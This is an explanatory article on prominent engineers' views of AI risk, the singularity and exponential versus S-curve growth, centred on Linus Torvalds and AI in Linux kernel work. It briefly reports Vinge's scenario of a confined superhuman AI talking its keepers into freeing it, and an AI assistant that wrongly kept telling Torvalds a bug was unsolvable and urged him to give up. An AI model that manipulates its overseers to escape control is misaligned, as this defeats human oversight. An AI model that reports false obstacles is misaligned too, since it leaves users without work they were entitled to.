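# What prominent software engineers think about AI risk and the singularity

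## Who are these engineers, and what do they disagree about?

Programmers, chip designers and computer scientists have argued in public since at least the 1990s about where artificial intelligence (AI) is heading. They disagree about whether AI poses a danger soon, whether a machine can have an intelligence like a person's, and whether technical progress will keep speeding up or will slow and level off. An answer to one of these questions settles very little about the other two, and many engineers say yes to some and no to others.

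### The people

Some of them wrote software that much of the world now runs on. Linus Torvalds started Linux, the operating-system kernel inside most servers and every Android phone, and wrote the first version of Git, which most programmers use to track changes to their code. Donald Knuth wrote *The Art of Computer Programming*, the standard work on algorithms, and the typesetting program TeX. John Carmack programmed the games Doom and Quake and later founded a company to work on general-purpose AI. Bill Joy wrote much of Berkeley Unix, co-founded Sun Microsystems and helped design three microprocessor architectures.

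Others founded companies or designed hardware. Gordon Moore co-founded Intel and gave his name to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Paul Allen and Bill Gates founded Microsoft, Steve Wozniak designed the first Apple computers, and Mitch Kapor founded Lotus, whose spreadsheet led many offices to buy the IBM PC. Gordon Bell designed minicomputers at Digital Equipment Corporation. T.J. Rodgers founded the chip maker Cypress Semiconductor. Jeff Hawkins founded Palm Computing and then Numenta, a company that models computer memory on the human neocortex.

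Others are computer scientists who work on AI itself. Rodney Brooks built robots at MIT and co-founded iRobot. Ray Kurzweil invented a reading machine for the blind and became the best-known advocate of the singularity. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun helped develop the neural networks behind today's systems, and they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

### One word, several meanings

The singularity is a supposed point at which technical progress, driven by smarter-than-human intelligence, becomes too fast for people to predict or control. Vernor Vinge, who gave the idea its best-known statement, was a computer scientist as well as a science fiction writer. He taught mathematics and computing at San Diego State University from 1972 to 2000, according to Zorpette and Horgan (2008) in *The Singularity*, a special report of the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum.

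In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), better known as *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end soon after. He saw four routes to it: a superhumanly intelligent computer, a large network that becomes superhumanly intelligent together with its users, an interface so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. The first three depend largely on hardware, which had improved steadily for decades. He extended that trend and wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. In the IEEE Spectrum report he stood by the 2030 date, which has not yet passed, provided no catastrophe intervened.

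Faster hardware alone would not make a singularity, so Vinge adds an argument about what drives progress. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, because every trial has to happen in the real world. People run trials in their heads, thousands of times faster. Minds that ran them faster still would leave people about as far behind as people left the animals, and they could invent even more intelligent minds. Vinge offered this as an analogy, and it doesn't measure how hard each new improvement would be to find.

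Vinge's 1993 essay also described the alternative to a singularity, the levelling-off in hardware that sceptics now cite against it. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants had estimated that hardware as powerful as the brain was ten to forty years away. A minority thought the largest computers of the day were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, in which case the gap might be a factor of ten billion. If this second minority was right, Vinge wrote, hardware performance would start to level off in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the design work needed for further gains. The machines would be very powerful but would never "wake up", and the period would be both a golden age and an end of progress.

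Vinge was pessimistic about the danger and listed human extinction among the possible outcomes. He thought that competition between states and firms would defeat any ban, and that confinement would fail too, because a mind that thought a million times faster than its keepers would have years of its own time to come up with "helpful advice" that would also set it free.

People who took up the word used it for different claims. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, sorted them in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), the research group he founded:

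- The intelligence explosion, which comes from the mathematician I. J. Good in the 1960s: a machine able to design better machines would set off a rapid chain of improvement.
- The limit of prediction, which is Vinge's: to know where the chess computer Deep Blue will move, you have to play as well as Deep Blue, so nobody can foresee what a smarter mind will do with the world.
- Accelerating change, which is Kurzweil's: technology feeds on itself and follows smooth curves, so that a careful forecaster can put a date on the arrival of AI.

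The three views support one another in their mild forms, but Yudkowsky argued that their strong forms contradict one another. For example, someone who extends Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe 2099 claims to predict what Vinge holds to be unpredictable. That person also assumes that progress will keep its old pace after machines take over the research, which Good denied.

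The labels show what each man emphasizes, but their ideas overlap. Vinge based his date for the singularity on a trend in hardware, much as Kurzweil does, and quoted Good on the runaway growth of machine intelligence. In the interview *Kurzweil, Ray*, Kurzweil described the singularity as an event so transformative that it is hard to see beyond, which is Vinge's idea of a horizon, and then discussed the yearly doubling of information technology.

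Yudkowsky also mentioned, and dismissed, a definition from an old list of frequently asked questions by the Extropians, a circle of technological optimists. It defined the singularity as the moment when technology develops fastest, just before it begins to slow. Progress that levels off passes through such a moment, so a believer and a sceptic could agree on every fact about the pace of progress and still disagree about whether a singularity had occurred.

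The word "singularity" still causes confusion. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that "we are now in the singularity", but he described a single exponential with no decisive tipping point, which is much nearer to Kurzweil's meaning than to Good's. Stephen Wolfram, the maker of the mathematics program Mathematica, began his reply to a Reddit question about the singularity by saying that different people mean different things by the word (*Stephen Wolfram Q&A*, 2016). In the IEEE Spectrum report, Hawkins objected to the word itself because a singularity in physics is a place where some quantity goes to infinity, and he knew of nothing in technology that does.

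### Three questions that come apart

The debate has at least three sides, because people who broadly agree about technological progress can still disagree about whether to welcome it. *Enthusiasts and Skeptics Debate Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes two camps, with Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis in one and Kapor and the computer scientist Jaron Lanier in the other. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, recounts a conversation in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998 that included three positions. Kurzweil said that technology would accelerate and that people would become robots or fuse with them. The philosopher John Searle replied that this could not happen, because robots could not be conscious. Joy had until then thought of sentient robots as science fiction, but he came away frightened, believing that Kurzweil might well be right about the pace. Kurzweil's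 forthcoming book described a utopia of near immortality, and Joy felt sure that it understated the dangers.

AI risk, the subject of Joy's question, covers three kinds of harm: misuse by people, accidents, and systems that act outside human control. Joy feared all three, from genetic engineering and nanotechnology as well as robotics. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and large facilities, but he argued that small groups could cause accidents and abuses with the new technologies using knowledge alone. He also took seriously a passage by the Unabomber, Theodore Kaczynski, quoted in Kurzweil's book, about how people might gradually become too dependent on machines to switch them off. Small groups could misuse these technologies even if machines never became smarter than people, so an engineer can reject Vinge's and Kurzweil's ideas about the singularity and still share Joy's worry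 about misuse.

Wozniak had a different fear, about control. According to Silicon UK's 2015 news report *Linux Founder*, he expected machines to eventually treat people like pets.

Searle's question about minds involves two different standards, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and human-like intelligence. AGI means AI that can do most of the intellectual work a person can. Human-like intelligence is a stronger standard, which requires a machine to think, understand or converse as a person does. Definitions of AGI vary a good deal. Brooks wrote in the IEEE Spectrum report that a true AGI would need the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language of a four-year-old, the manual dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old. A system that could do a lawyer's work would still fail this test if it lacked the dexterity.

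In the same report, Moore based his scepticism on a similar gap. He allowed that machines might become intellectually more capable than people, but doubted that they would match the rest of what evolution has produced, including the use of fingers. He added that he did not know why he felt that way, so his view is little more than an expert's hunch. The technology chief of Intel, Moore's old company, took a different view a year later, saying that machines could ultimately match human intelligence, according to HPCwire's *Intel CTO* (2009). Kurzweil commonly cites Moore's law in support of a singularity that Moore himself thought unlikely.

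Engineers also disagree about the shape of progress. Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage per period, so the doubling time stays the same. An S-curve looks almost identical at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. Some engineers who reject the singularity still expect exponential growth. Rodgers told IEEE Spectrum that he did not believe in technological singularities, but that people would go on getting freer, better educated and smarter, "exponentially so". Hawkins, by contrast, expected no runaway growth, because exponential growth consumes exponentially more matter, energy and time. He still expected machines that are creative, sometimes self-aware and more intelligent than people, perhaps soon.

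Many of the sceptics dispute the date more than the possibility. In a 2011 article, partly reprinted in *Existential risk from AI*, Allen and Mark Greaves supposed that a singularity "might one day occur" but thought it was a very long way off. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarises their argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that brain science would not supply the software by 2045. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson granted that superintelligent AI and uploaded brains might exist a century from now, but thought them less likely than his fellow enthusiasts did. Kurzweil's dates are much earlier. In Futurism's *Experts Weigh in on AI and the Singularity* (2017), he expects computers as capable as the brain in 2029.

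Torvalds is unusual in being sceptical on all three questions, which he answered in a single reply to a reader in Slashdot's *Interviews* in June 2015.

### Who said what, and when

Each row below gives what one person said on the date shown. "No statement found" means that the person did not address the question on that occasion, though several of these engineers have addressed it at other times.

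| Person | Date | Danger | Human-like intelligence | Shape of progress | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge | 1993 | Extinction is possible; confinement fails | Superhuman minds between 2005 and 2030 | Runaway, unless hardware levels off first | Vinge |
| Joy | 2000 | Yes: misuse, accidents and loss of control | Intelligent robots are a realistic prospect | Moore's law pace for another 30 years | Joy |
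| Kurzweil | 1998 and 2017 | Expects a utopia (1998) | Computers as capable as the brain in 2029 (2017) | Accelerates (1998) | Joy; Futurism |
| Moore | 2008 | No statement found | Doubtful, at least for a long time | Singularity unlikely, at least for a long time | Zorpette and Horgan |
| Hawkins | 2008 | No statement found | Yes, and some machines will be self-aware | No runaway; growth meets limits | Zorpette and Horgan |
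| Brooks | 2008 | No need to fear machines; people will merge with them | Yes, but probably not before 2030 | Gradual: "a period, not an event" | Zorpette and Horgan |
| Bell | 2008 | No statement found | Broadly accepts machines that out-solve people | Cannot see what would carry the exponential onward | Zorpette and Horgan |
| Rodgers | 2008 | No statement found | No statement found | Exponential improvement, no singularity | Zorpette and Horgan |
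| Allen | 2011 | No statement found | Not by 2045 | Singularity possible, but very far off | AI Impacts; *Existential risk from AI* |
| Torvalds | 2015 | Nothing to fear | Specialised tools, nothing human-like | S-curve | Slashdot |
| Wozniak | 2015 | Machines will treat people like pets | No statement found | No statement found | Silicon UK |

The dates matter because every row is older than the systems people now argue about. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. ChatGPT and its rival Claude are each built on a large language model (LLM), a neural network that learns from a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. This training produced programs that can converse on almost any subject and write working code, abilities that bear directly on the question of human-like intelligence.

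An agent uses such a model to carry out a task over many steps. The model proposes an action, such as running a command or opening a web page. A surrounding program executes the action and returns the result, and the model then proposes the next one. An agent's mistakes can affect the world directly, whereas a chatbot's mostly do so through a person who acts on them, so the old question about control now comes up in ordinary software work.

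Allen died in 2018, before any of this. Moore died in 2023, and Vinge and Bell in 2024.

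## Why did Linus Torvalds call the singularity bad science fiction, and what does he say now?

Torvalds's best-known opinion on AI is still the one he gave in a 2015 Slashdot interview. A reader noted that Marvin Minsky, Larry Page and Ray Kurzweil expected AI to be a great gift to mankind while Bill Joy and Elon Musk feared it, and asked where Torvalds stood. He replied that he saw nothing to fear, and he called the singularity science fiction, "and not very good SciFi at that". Later events have tested much of the argument in his short reply.

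### The argument of 2015

Torvalds expected AI to be something very much like recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and keep a memory of earlier items. Programmers would train such a network instead of writing its rules. Older AI programs, in languages such as Prolog, followed explicit rules, so people thought they understood how the programs reached their decisions. A trained network has no such rules to read, and Torvalds concluded that it wouldn't be "reliable" in the traditional computer sense.

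Torvalds reasoned that unreliable software is hard to turn into a product, which would limit where companies used neural networks, how large the networks grew and what inputs and outputs they handled. He therefore expected specialised systems for tasks such as recognising language or patterns, and nothing human-like, and joked that nobody would have an existential crisis because a dishwasher had started to discuss Sartre.

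Torvalds didn't say why he expected recurrent networks in particular. He also gave no separate reason for being unafraid. His lack of fear seems to rest on his forecast that AI will be specialised, since a system that only recognises patterns is not going to take control of anything. But that ignores misuse and accidents. A system whose decisions nobody understands is likely to cause accidents, so his own premise could just as well have led him to worry.

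Torvalds had a different argument against the singularity. He took the idea to mean unending exponential growth and asked what drugs its believers were on. He granted that Moore's law had followed an impressive exponential for decades, but he held that every such curve is only the beginning of an S-curve. Silicon UK ended its quotation just before this reason, so its readers saw the joke about drugs without the argument.

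Growth may well have to level off somewhere, but Torvalds did not say where the limit for AI lies, which leaves a gap in his argument. A singularity in Vinge's sense does not require endless growth, so it could still happen if progress slows only after machines have far surpassed people.

Torvalds's view of technology helps to explain why the singularity struck him as absurd. In the same interview he called radical new ideas overrated and said that technology evolves through "plodding detail work". In 2007 the programmer Simon Willison posted a similar remark by Torvalds, that nobody can design anything better than the results of "ruthless massively parallel trial-and-error with a feedback cycle". Someone who believes this will expect less from a superhuman designer than Vinge did, because Vinge thought faster minds could do their trials in their heads. Torvalds did not make this connection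 himself, and his remark could also count in favour of AI, because training a neural network is a massively parallel process of trial, error and feedback.

### How the forecasts turned out

Torvalds was right that AI would come from neural networks, but he expected a different type. Most large language models use the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. It relates all the words of a passage to one another directly, so it doesn't need to carry a memory from word to word. Transformers also get their behaviour from training, so his point about reliability applies to them too.

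The specialised, targeted kind of AI that Torvalds had described did spread, including to his own project. The kernel developer Ted Ts'o points out in *Quote of the week* (2026) that since at least 2018, neural networks have helped pick out bug fixes worth copying back into the older, stable versions of Linux.

But AI did not stay specialised. Companies now sell general models that can each translate, do office work, write programs and discuss Sartre. Whether such a model is human-like is a separate and harder question, but the forecast that unreliability would confine neural networks to narrow inputs and outputs was wrong.

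As Torvalds assumed in that forecast, language models still "hallucinate", meaning they produce false statements that look just like true ones. He expected this to keep them out of most products, but many people accept an unreliable tool when mistakes do little harm or when somebody can check the output. Checking takes time, though, and in Linux that work fell on the maintainers, the developers who decide which changes go into each part of the kernel.

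### From mockery to a guitar pedal

Torvalds dislikes giving talks, so most of his later remarks come from onstage conversations with Dirk Hohndel, an open-source executive and friend. In December 2023, Hohndel asked him whether programmers would submit AI-written code to the kernel. According to It's FOSS's *Linus Torvalds Spent Years Dismissing AI, Only to Vouch for It*, Torvalds guessed that some already did. Hallucinated code didn't worry him much, since programmers were "doing just fine at making mistakes" without AI.

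In April 2024 Torvalds found the excitement about AI "hilarious" and proposed waiting ten years to see where it went, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds on 'Hilarious' AI Hype*. Later that year in Vienna, he called AI 90 percent marketing and 10 percent reality.

Torvalds objected mainly to the hype, and his remarks were less dismissive than they sound out of context. In the April conversation he also said he looked forward to AI tools that find bugs, and described smarter tools as the next inevitable step. In Vienna, according to TechSpot, he said that AI would change the world and that its real uses would become clear in about five years.

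In August 2025 Jonathan Corbet, who edits the Linux news site LWN, wrote in *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development* that the kernel community had been relatively insulated from AI programming tools and had not yet seen a flood of "vibe-coded" patches (Corbet, 2025). A patch is a proposed change to the code, and vibe coding means describing a program to an AI and more or less trusting the code it produces. That November Torvalds told Hohndel that he was fairly positive about vibe coding as a way for people to learn, but not for anything that mattered.

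By January 2026, Torvalds had used AI to write code. He was building a digital guitar pedal as a hobby and wanted a program in Python, a language he barely knew, to display audio samples. At first he copied examples from web searches. Then, as Willison quotes him, he "cut out the middle-man -- me" and had Google's Antigravity, an AI programming tool, write it.

That month he also argued against using the kernel's documentation to take a stand on AI. In a message reported in PC Gamer's *There is *zero* point in talking about AI slop*, he wrote that there was "zero point" in discussing AI slop, or careless machine-made work, there. He reasoned that people who submit careless AI patches won't label them, so a rule in the documentation would not catch them. In April 2026 the kernel project adopted a narrower policy. AI-assisted code must comply with the kernel's licence, and a tag can name the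 tool used. A person must review the code and sign for it, and an AI tool may not add that signature.

### The flood of bug reports

On 20 May 2026, at a conference in Minneapolis, Torvalds said that things had changed "about half a year ago" and that the last two kernel releases contained about 20 percent more commits, or recorded changes, than had been normal for years. *Dirk and Linus discuss AI and kernel development* (Brockmeier, 2026) reports that he first suspected companies were hurrying to get their code into version 7.0 because of the round number. OpenNET (2026), a Russian account of the same talk, attributes the increase to AI tools, which had become good enough for many developers and were being used more in nearly every part of the work.

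The worst trouble was on the kernel's security mailing list, a confidential list with few members. Different people ran the same AI tools on the kernel, found the same bugs and reported those that might have security implications. The list's members then spent their time forwarding reports to the developers who knew that code, or replying that somebody had fixed the bug a week or a month before. TechRadar's *Linux founder Linus Torvalds says AI is a “gateway drug” into programming* quotes a mid-May message in which Torvalds described the list as "almost entirely unmanageable".

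Torvalds's remedy was to treat any security bug found with AI as public knowledge, because "100 other people also found it with AI", as quoted in TechRadar's *'AI is a great tool, but it's a tool'*. Maintainers normally keep such a bug secret so they can fix it before attackers learn of it. Giving up secrecy makes sense only if attackers can find the bug just as easily with the same tools. So although Torvalds talks about a workload problem, he concedes one form of AI risk, misuse by people, in proposing this rule.

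The flood also disturbed the release schedule. Each kernel version goes through about seven release candidates, and the late ones should contain little besides fixes for regressions, which are things that used to work but no longer do. Neowin reported that the fifth candidate in May was unusually large because of what Torvalds called "totally trivial stuff". Much of it came from AI-assisted bug hunting, and he told developers to save such fixes for the next version.

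Torvalds described the problems with LLM-generated bug reports and patches more fully in Mumbai on 16 June, the date in the schedule of Open Source Summit India (2026). He said that until early that year, LLMs had produced more junk than useful code, and people could spend a lot of effort finding out that a machine-written report was untrue. Even when the bug was real, the proposed fix was often a "mindless band-aid" that removed one symptom and left the cause to do damage elsewhere. He wanted the person who had run the LLM to send a suggested patch and discuss it with the maintainers. According to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds on AI, Junk Patches, Humans, and Godzilla* (2026), he would still rather be embarrassed by AI-found bugs than leave them in place, since kernel developers should probably have found some of them twenty years ago.

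### The message of July 2026

The statement that made headlines came out of a dispute about Sashiko, an AI system that reads patches on the kernel's public mailing lists and flags possible errors. Google pays for the public service. Laurent Pinchart, a kernel developer, proposed that maintainers check Sashiko's comments before anyone forwarded them, so that patch authors wouldn't have to sort out the false alarms. Roman Gushchin, one of Sashiko's creators, answered that checking every comment by hand would defeat its purpose of relieving overworked maintainers. Pinchart had cited guidance from the Software Freedom Conservancy, a free-software charity, and Gushchin asked whether the kernel project shared what he saw as the charity's negative attitude to LLMs. A Russian news post by unclestephen (2026), *Линус Торвальдс предложил противникам использования ИИ форкнуть Linux или уйти*, describes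 the exchange.

Torvalds replied on 14 July that it did not. He wrote that AI is a tool "and it's clearly a useful one", though this had perhaps not been clear even a year before. Anyone who objected could fork Linux (copy the code and develop a separate version) or walk away. Nobody would have to use AI, but he would ignore people who tried to stop others from using it. He acknowledged that the economics of AI were still an open question. He left Pinchart's practical proposal undecided and asked only that the tools help maintainers instead of causing them pain. Phoronix's *Linus Torvalds Reaffirms That Linux Is Not "Anti-AI"* prints his message in full.

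Torvalds presented this as a decision on technical merit. The programmer DeVault argues in *AI in Linux* that the kernel has never been so neutral, because its choice of licence is political too and Torvalds argued from ethics when he rejected version 3 of that licence. Another kernel developer, Lyude Paul, made a more practical objection in a message that Corbet quoted. She wrote that for people who need their jobs, guidelines that go beyond personal responsibility for the code may be the only thing that lets them work carefully when an employer would rather they didn't. Torvalds doesn't address either objection in his message, and both hold even if AI is as useful as he thinks.

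His own use of AI soon went further. In Mumbai he had said that, in his experience, LLMs were not yet good enough for kernel fixes. On 22 August Willison quoted a note attached to a graphics driver fix that Torvalds had made after what Torvalds called a "debug session from hell". An AI had done much of the routine work, but it had also told him several times that the problem was unsolvable and that they should just write a report. Torvalds persisted, the AI kept adding debugging code and analysing the results, and in the end he let it write the description of the fix.

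In Prague in October, Torvalds told Hohndel that he used to think AI was "just not very good" but now really liked using it, as Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds On Why AI Works For Him* (2026) reports. He recommended it to beginners as a "gateway drug" into programming, because their first efforts look pitiful beside today's polished software and AI makes those efforts more rewarding. He advised great care when using it for anything "real and important".

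The maintainers' workload was still a problem. Torvalds said that about three quarters of the discussion at their meeting the day before had been about making AI tools less stressful and more useful. The maintainers were also using more AI to manage the work. A kernel message from August, which davidgerard quoted, describes a team that was "completely overwhelmed" and now had several AI models review each patch, which eliminated some of the hallucinations. Meta paid for the reviews. Torvalds confirmed that bots sometimes end up talking to each other. In his judgement, which is well informed but not based on measurement, the code was improving on the whole.

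### Is AI a tool like a compiler?

Torvalds explains his position by comparing AI to the tools he grew up with. As a boy he wrote machine code, the raw numbers that a processor executes. Then he discovered the assembler, which turns short written instructions into those numbers, and later the compiler, which translates a more readable language such as C. He sees AI as the next step in this series. He said compilers had made programmers a thousand times more productive and at first estimated that AI would add a factor of ten. In Mumbai he withdrew the estimate for AI as "not scientific".

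The comparison also explains why he gets angry at people who boast that AI writes 99 percent of their code. He pointed out that compilers generate practically all of the machine code in any modern program, and nobody gives them the credit. He has a point, because we can learn little about who decided what a program should do from the share of its lines that a tool produced. He also insists that programmers must understand the code to maintain it, and he still reads what AI generates for him, down to the assembly language.

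The comparison between LLMs and compilers fails on reliability. A programming language has a defined meaning, and a compiler that doesn't preserve it has a bug that someone can demonstrate and fix. A request in English has no such definition. An LLM may answer the same request with different programs, and any of them may be wrong while looking right. *Supporting kernel development with large language models* (Corbet, 2025) reports that Sasha Levin, a kernel developer who uses LLMs in his work, called them pattern-matching engines with a very large number of parameters. Developers rarely read a compiler's output, but the kernel's policy requires them to review what an AI writes before they sign off on it. Torvalds made the same distinction in 2015, when he said that trained systems would not be reliable in the way computers traditionally are.

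In Torvalds's debugging session in August, for example, the AI wrongly concluded that the bug was unsolvable, and a less experienced or less stubborn programmer might have accepted that. When a compiler rejects a program, by contrast, it reports a rule that the program breaks.

The compiler comparison is even weaker as a guide to the future. A compiler never takes over the programmer's part of the work, but Torvalds has handed more of his to AI within a single year, first a small display program and then much of the labour of a difficult kernel fix. The comparison describes how he works with AI in 2026, with a person setting the goal and judging the result, but it gives no reason to think that this division of labour will last. It also doesn't settle whether AI is dangerous, since a tool that finds security holes is as useful to an attacker as to a maintainer.

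### What he changed his mind about

In 2024, Torvalds expected to wait five years for clear uses for AI, but less than two years later he considered its usefulness settled. He says the tools improved, and his own experience with them supports this.

No statement by Torvalds since 2015 on the singularity, superintelligence or an AI catastrophe has turned up, although he may have made one. His reported remarks from December 2023 to October 2026 deal with hype, programming, the burden on maintainers and the economics of AI. The closest thing is a June 2026 message to the kernel mailing list, *Terminators and AI*, in which asdx52 asked him whether it had been shortsighted to say, years earlier, that he didn't care about "terminators" running Linux. The message only paraphrases an old remark, so it is poor evidence of what Torvalds thinks now.

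He also has not withdrawn the S-curve argument or said that AI has become human-like or dangerous. People who quote "not very good SciFi" as his current view are relying on an answer he gave more than seven years before ChatGPT came out.

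## Is progress exponential, or does it follow an S-curve?

Torvalds rejected the singularity because he believed that every exponential is only the beginning of an S-curve. Ray Kurzweil agrees that any single technology follows an S-curve, but he expects a new technology to take over whenever an old one levels off, so that progress as a whole keeps accelerating. Decades of data have not settled the matter, partly because the early part of an S-curve is nearly identical to an exponential.

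### Two curves with the same beginning

A quantity grows exponentially if it doubles in every period of a fixed length:

x(t) = x₀ × 2^(t/T)

Here x₀ is the starting value and T is the doubling time. Nothing in the formula ever slows the growth down.

The simplest S-curve is the logistic. The physicist Theodore Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, derives it from the rule that growth is proportional both to the growth already achieved and to the growth still to come. For example, rabbits in a fenced field multiply slowly at first because there are few of them, and slowly at the end because little grass remains. The formula is:

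X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

M is the ceiling, α sets the steepness, and t₀ is the midpoint, when the quantity reaches half the ceiling. Long before the midpoint, the curve is almost exactly exponential.

Suppose something starts at 1, roughly doubles each period at first, and has a ceiling of 1,000. Its S-curve is f(t) = 1000 / (1 + 999 × 2^(−t)). The table compares this curve with a pure exponential and with a second S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000,000.

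| Periods | Exponential | S-curve, ceiling 1,000 | S-curve, ceiling 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 32 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,023 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 31,728 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 999 | 511,856 |

After five periods the three curves differ by about 3 percent, which is less than the error in most measurements of technology. Someone with only those five periods of data could not tell whether the ceiling was a thousand or a million, or whether there was one at all.

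This weakens confident claims on both sides. An enthusiast can't justify extending the line just because it has been straight so far. A sceptic who says the line must bend is probably right, but can't say when, and the ceiling may lie far above the level that matters. For the singularity, that level is human ability, and neither formula shows where it falls on the curve. The timing of the bend is also not very sensitive to the ceiling. In the example, raising the ceiling a thousandfold delays the midpoint by only ten doublings, from period 10 to period 20.

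Neither an exponential nor an S-curve is a singularity in the mathematical sense. As Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* explains, mathematicians use the term when the growth rate of a quantity goes to infinity. An exponential has a finite value at every date. Hyperbolic growth reaches infinity in a finite time because each doubling takes less time than the last. If the doublings take eight years, then four, then two and so on, infinitely many fit into sixteen years.

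### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, accepts that technological growth stays finite but argues that it will look infinite to people whose minds have not improved. His law rests on two feedback loops. First, engineers use the best tools of one generation to build the next, so better computers help design better computers. Second, as computing becomes more useful for its price, people spend more on improving it.

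Kurzweil turns the first loop into a small model. Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. Knowledge then grows in proportion to itself, which is exponential growth. For the second loop he multiplies V by a budget that also grows exponentially, and the growth rate itself then rises exponentially. He calls this double exponential growth. (The solution he prints is a slightly slower curve, whose growth rate rises in a straight line, but his equations do give the double exponential.)

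The model assumes that a given amount of computing always yields the same amount of new knowledge. If each discovery is harder than the last, as Paul Allen argued with his "complexity brake", that yield falls and growth can slow.

As evidence, Kurzweil plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. He estimated that it doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. The machines belonged to five successive "paradigms", or basic methods: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, the only one that Moore's law covers.

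He bases his answer to the S-curve objection on this history. He grants that Moore's law is an S-curve and predicted that it would end by 2019. But he holds that a new paradigm takes over as the old one nears its limit, and that innovation "turns the S curve of any specific paradigm into a continuing exponential".

Kurzweil also has an answer to the argument about resources that Jeff Hawkins made in 2008. He thinks technological evolution draws on its own improving tools and on human ingenuity in a changing market, which don't run out the way food does for rabbits in a new habitat. He accepts that matter and energy set a final limit, but he doesn't expect it to have an effect for a couple of centuries.

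Computing has continued to get much cheaper, as Kurzweil forecast, and an updated version of his chart ends with seven Nvidia graphics processors. But those are integrated circuits, so the trend has continued without the new paradigm he thought it would need. He said the "obvious" sixth paradigm was circuits built in three dimensions, perhaps from carbon nanotubes. Manufacturers now stack some chips in layers, but the layers are still silicon.

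Kurzweil's dates were too early. He expected $1,000 to buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, his estimate of the human brain's capacity, around 2023. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card that cost about $1,600 that year, could do about 1.3 × 10¹⁵ per second at best, in the low-precision arithmetic that suits neural networks. That is roughly 1/25 of what he predicted per dollar. Kurzweil might point out that this puts him less than five years off if computing power per dollar doubles every year, but whether it still does is part of the dispute.

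### Does the chain of S-curves level off too?

Modis replies that a chain of S-curves can have a ceiling of its own. Chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, and Italy built its railways in three waves. Each wave followed an S-curve, and in each case the waves together formed a larger one that also levelled off. Gordon Bell raised a related doubt in 2008, when he had trouble seeing the particular transitions that would keep progress exponential from one technology to the next.

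Modis and Kurzweil draw opposite conclusions from shortening cycles of innovation. Kurzweil says that the time between paradigm shifts halves every decade, and takes this as a sign of acceleration. In Modis's scheme, the small S-curves get longer until the large one is half complete and then get shorter again, so shorter cycles can be a sign of exhaustion. He imagines a worker on a computer maker's loading dock who notices that the product names on the boxes change three times as often as they used to, and concludes that the technology is about 87 percent exhausted. Unlike Kurzweil, Modis expects late steps to be smaller as well as shorter, so testing the two readings requires measuring how much each new product improves on the last, as well as counting products.

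Modis also disputes the "knee" that Kurzweil sees in his curves, the point where growth suddenly turns upward. An exponential has no such point. It is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and on an ordinary scale, changing the vertical scale moves the apparent bend. This objection is correct, and it applies to any chart that places the present just before a steep rise.

His next argument is weaker. He redefines the knee as the point at which growth begins to seriously affect society, and estimates from three examples that this happens at 7 to 13 percent of the ceiling. At most a fourteenfold increase would then remain after the knee, too little for a singularity. But he admits that his definition is subjective, and his estimate comes from processes whose ceilings he thought he already knew. Another technology might begin to change society at only 1 percent of its ceiling, which would leave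 room for a hundredfold increase.

Modis's own S-curves show how hard it is to tell where a ceiling lies. He believed that internet use had levelled off at 72 percent of Americans and would not rise much above 67 percent in the European Union, but more than nine in ten people in both places now use it. He offered American oil production as a model case, since an exponential fits the data from 1859 to 1951 about as well as a logistic does and fails only later. But fracking, a new technology, pushed output past its 1970 peak in 2018, much as Kurzweil would expect.

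World population is an even clearer example of how much an S-curve forecast depends on the starting date of the data. Modis fits the twentieth century with an S-curve that is already flattening. When he uses data from the time of Christ onward, he gets a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people around the year 2700, give or take 75 percent. That ceiling is more than a hundred times the one he gets from the twentieth-century data.

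Modis's case is stronger against the most extreme form of Kurzweil's claim. He counted major milestones in the history of life and technology and found that, if they kept arriving exponentially faster, 2025 alone would bring more of them than the whole twentieth century, but nothing like that happened. In a later update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis notes that an exponential predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, none of which he thinks occurred. His logistic curve puts the next one around 2033, and he says it could be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. However, the test depends on Modis's judgement of what counts as a milestone, and someone else might count the deep learning of the 2010s.

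In *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook of the field, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig note that progress in a single technology usually speeds up at first and slows down later, following an S-curve rather than the hyperbola that a literal singularity would need. Kurzweil accepts this about particular areas, so this is an objection to his view only if AI, or technology as a whole, behaves like one area. An S-curve with a high enough ceiling would not remove the dangers of AI, and Russell himself is one of the best-known computer scientists to warn about them.

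### What Gordon Moore thought of Moore's law

Both sides cite Moore. In his 1965 *Electronics* article, "Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits", he observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he revised the period to two years. The often-quoted figure of eighteen months comes from David House, another Intel executive.

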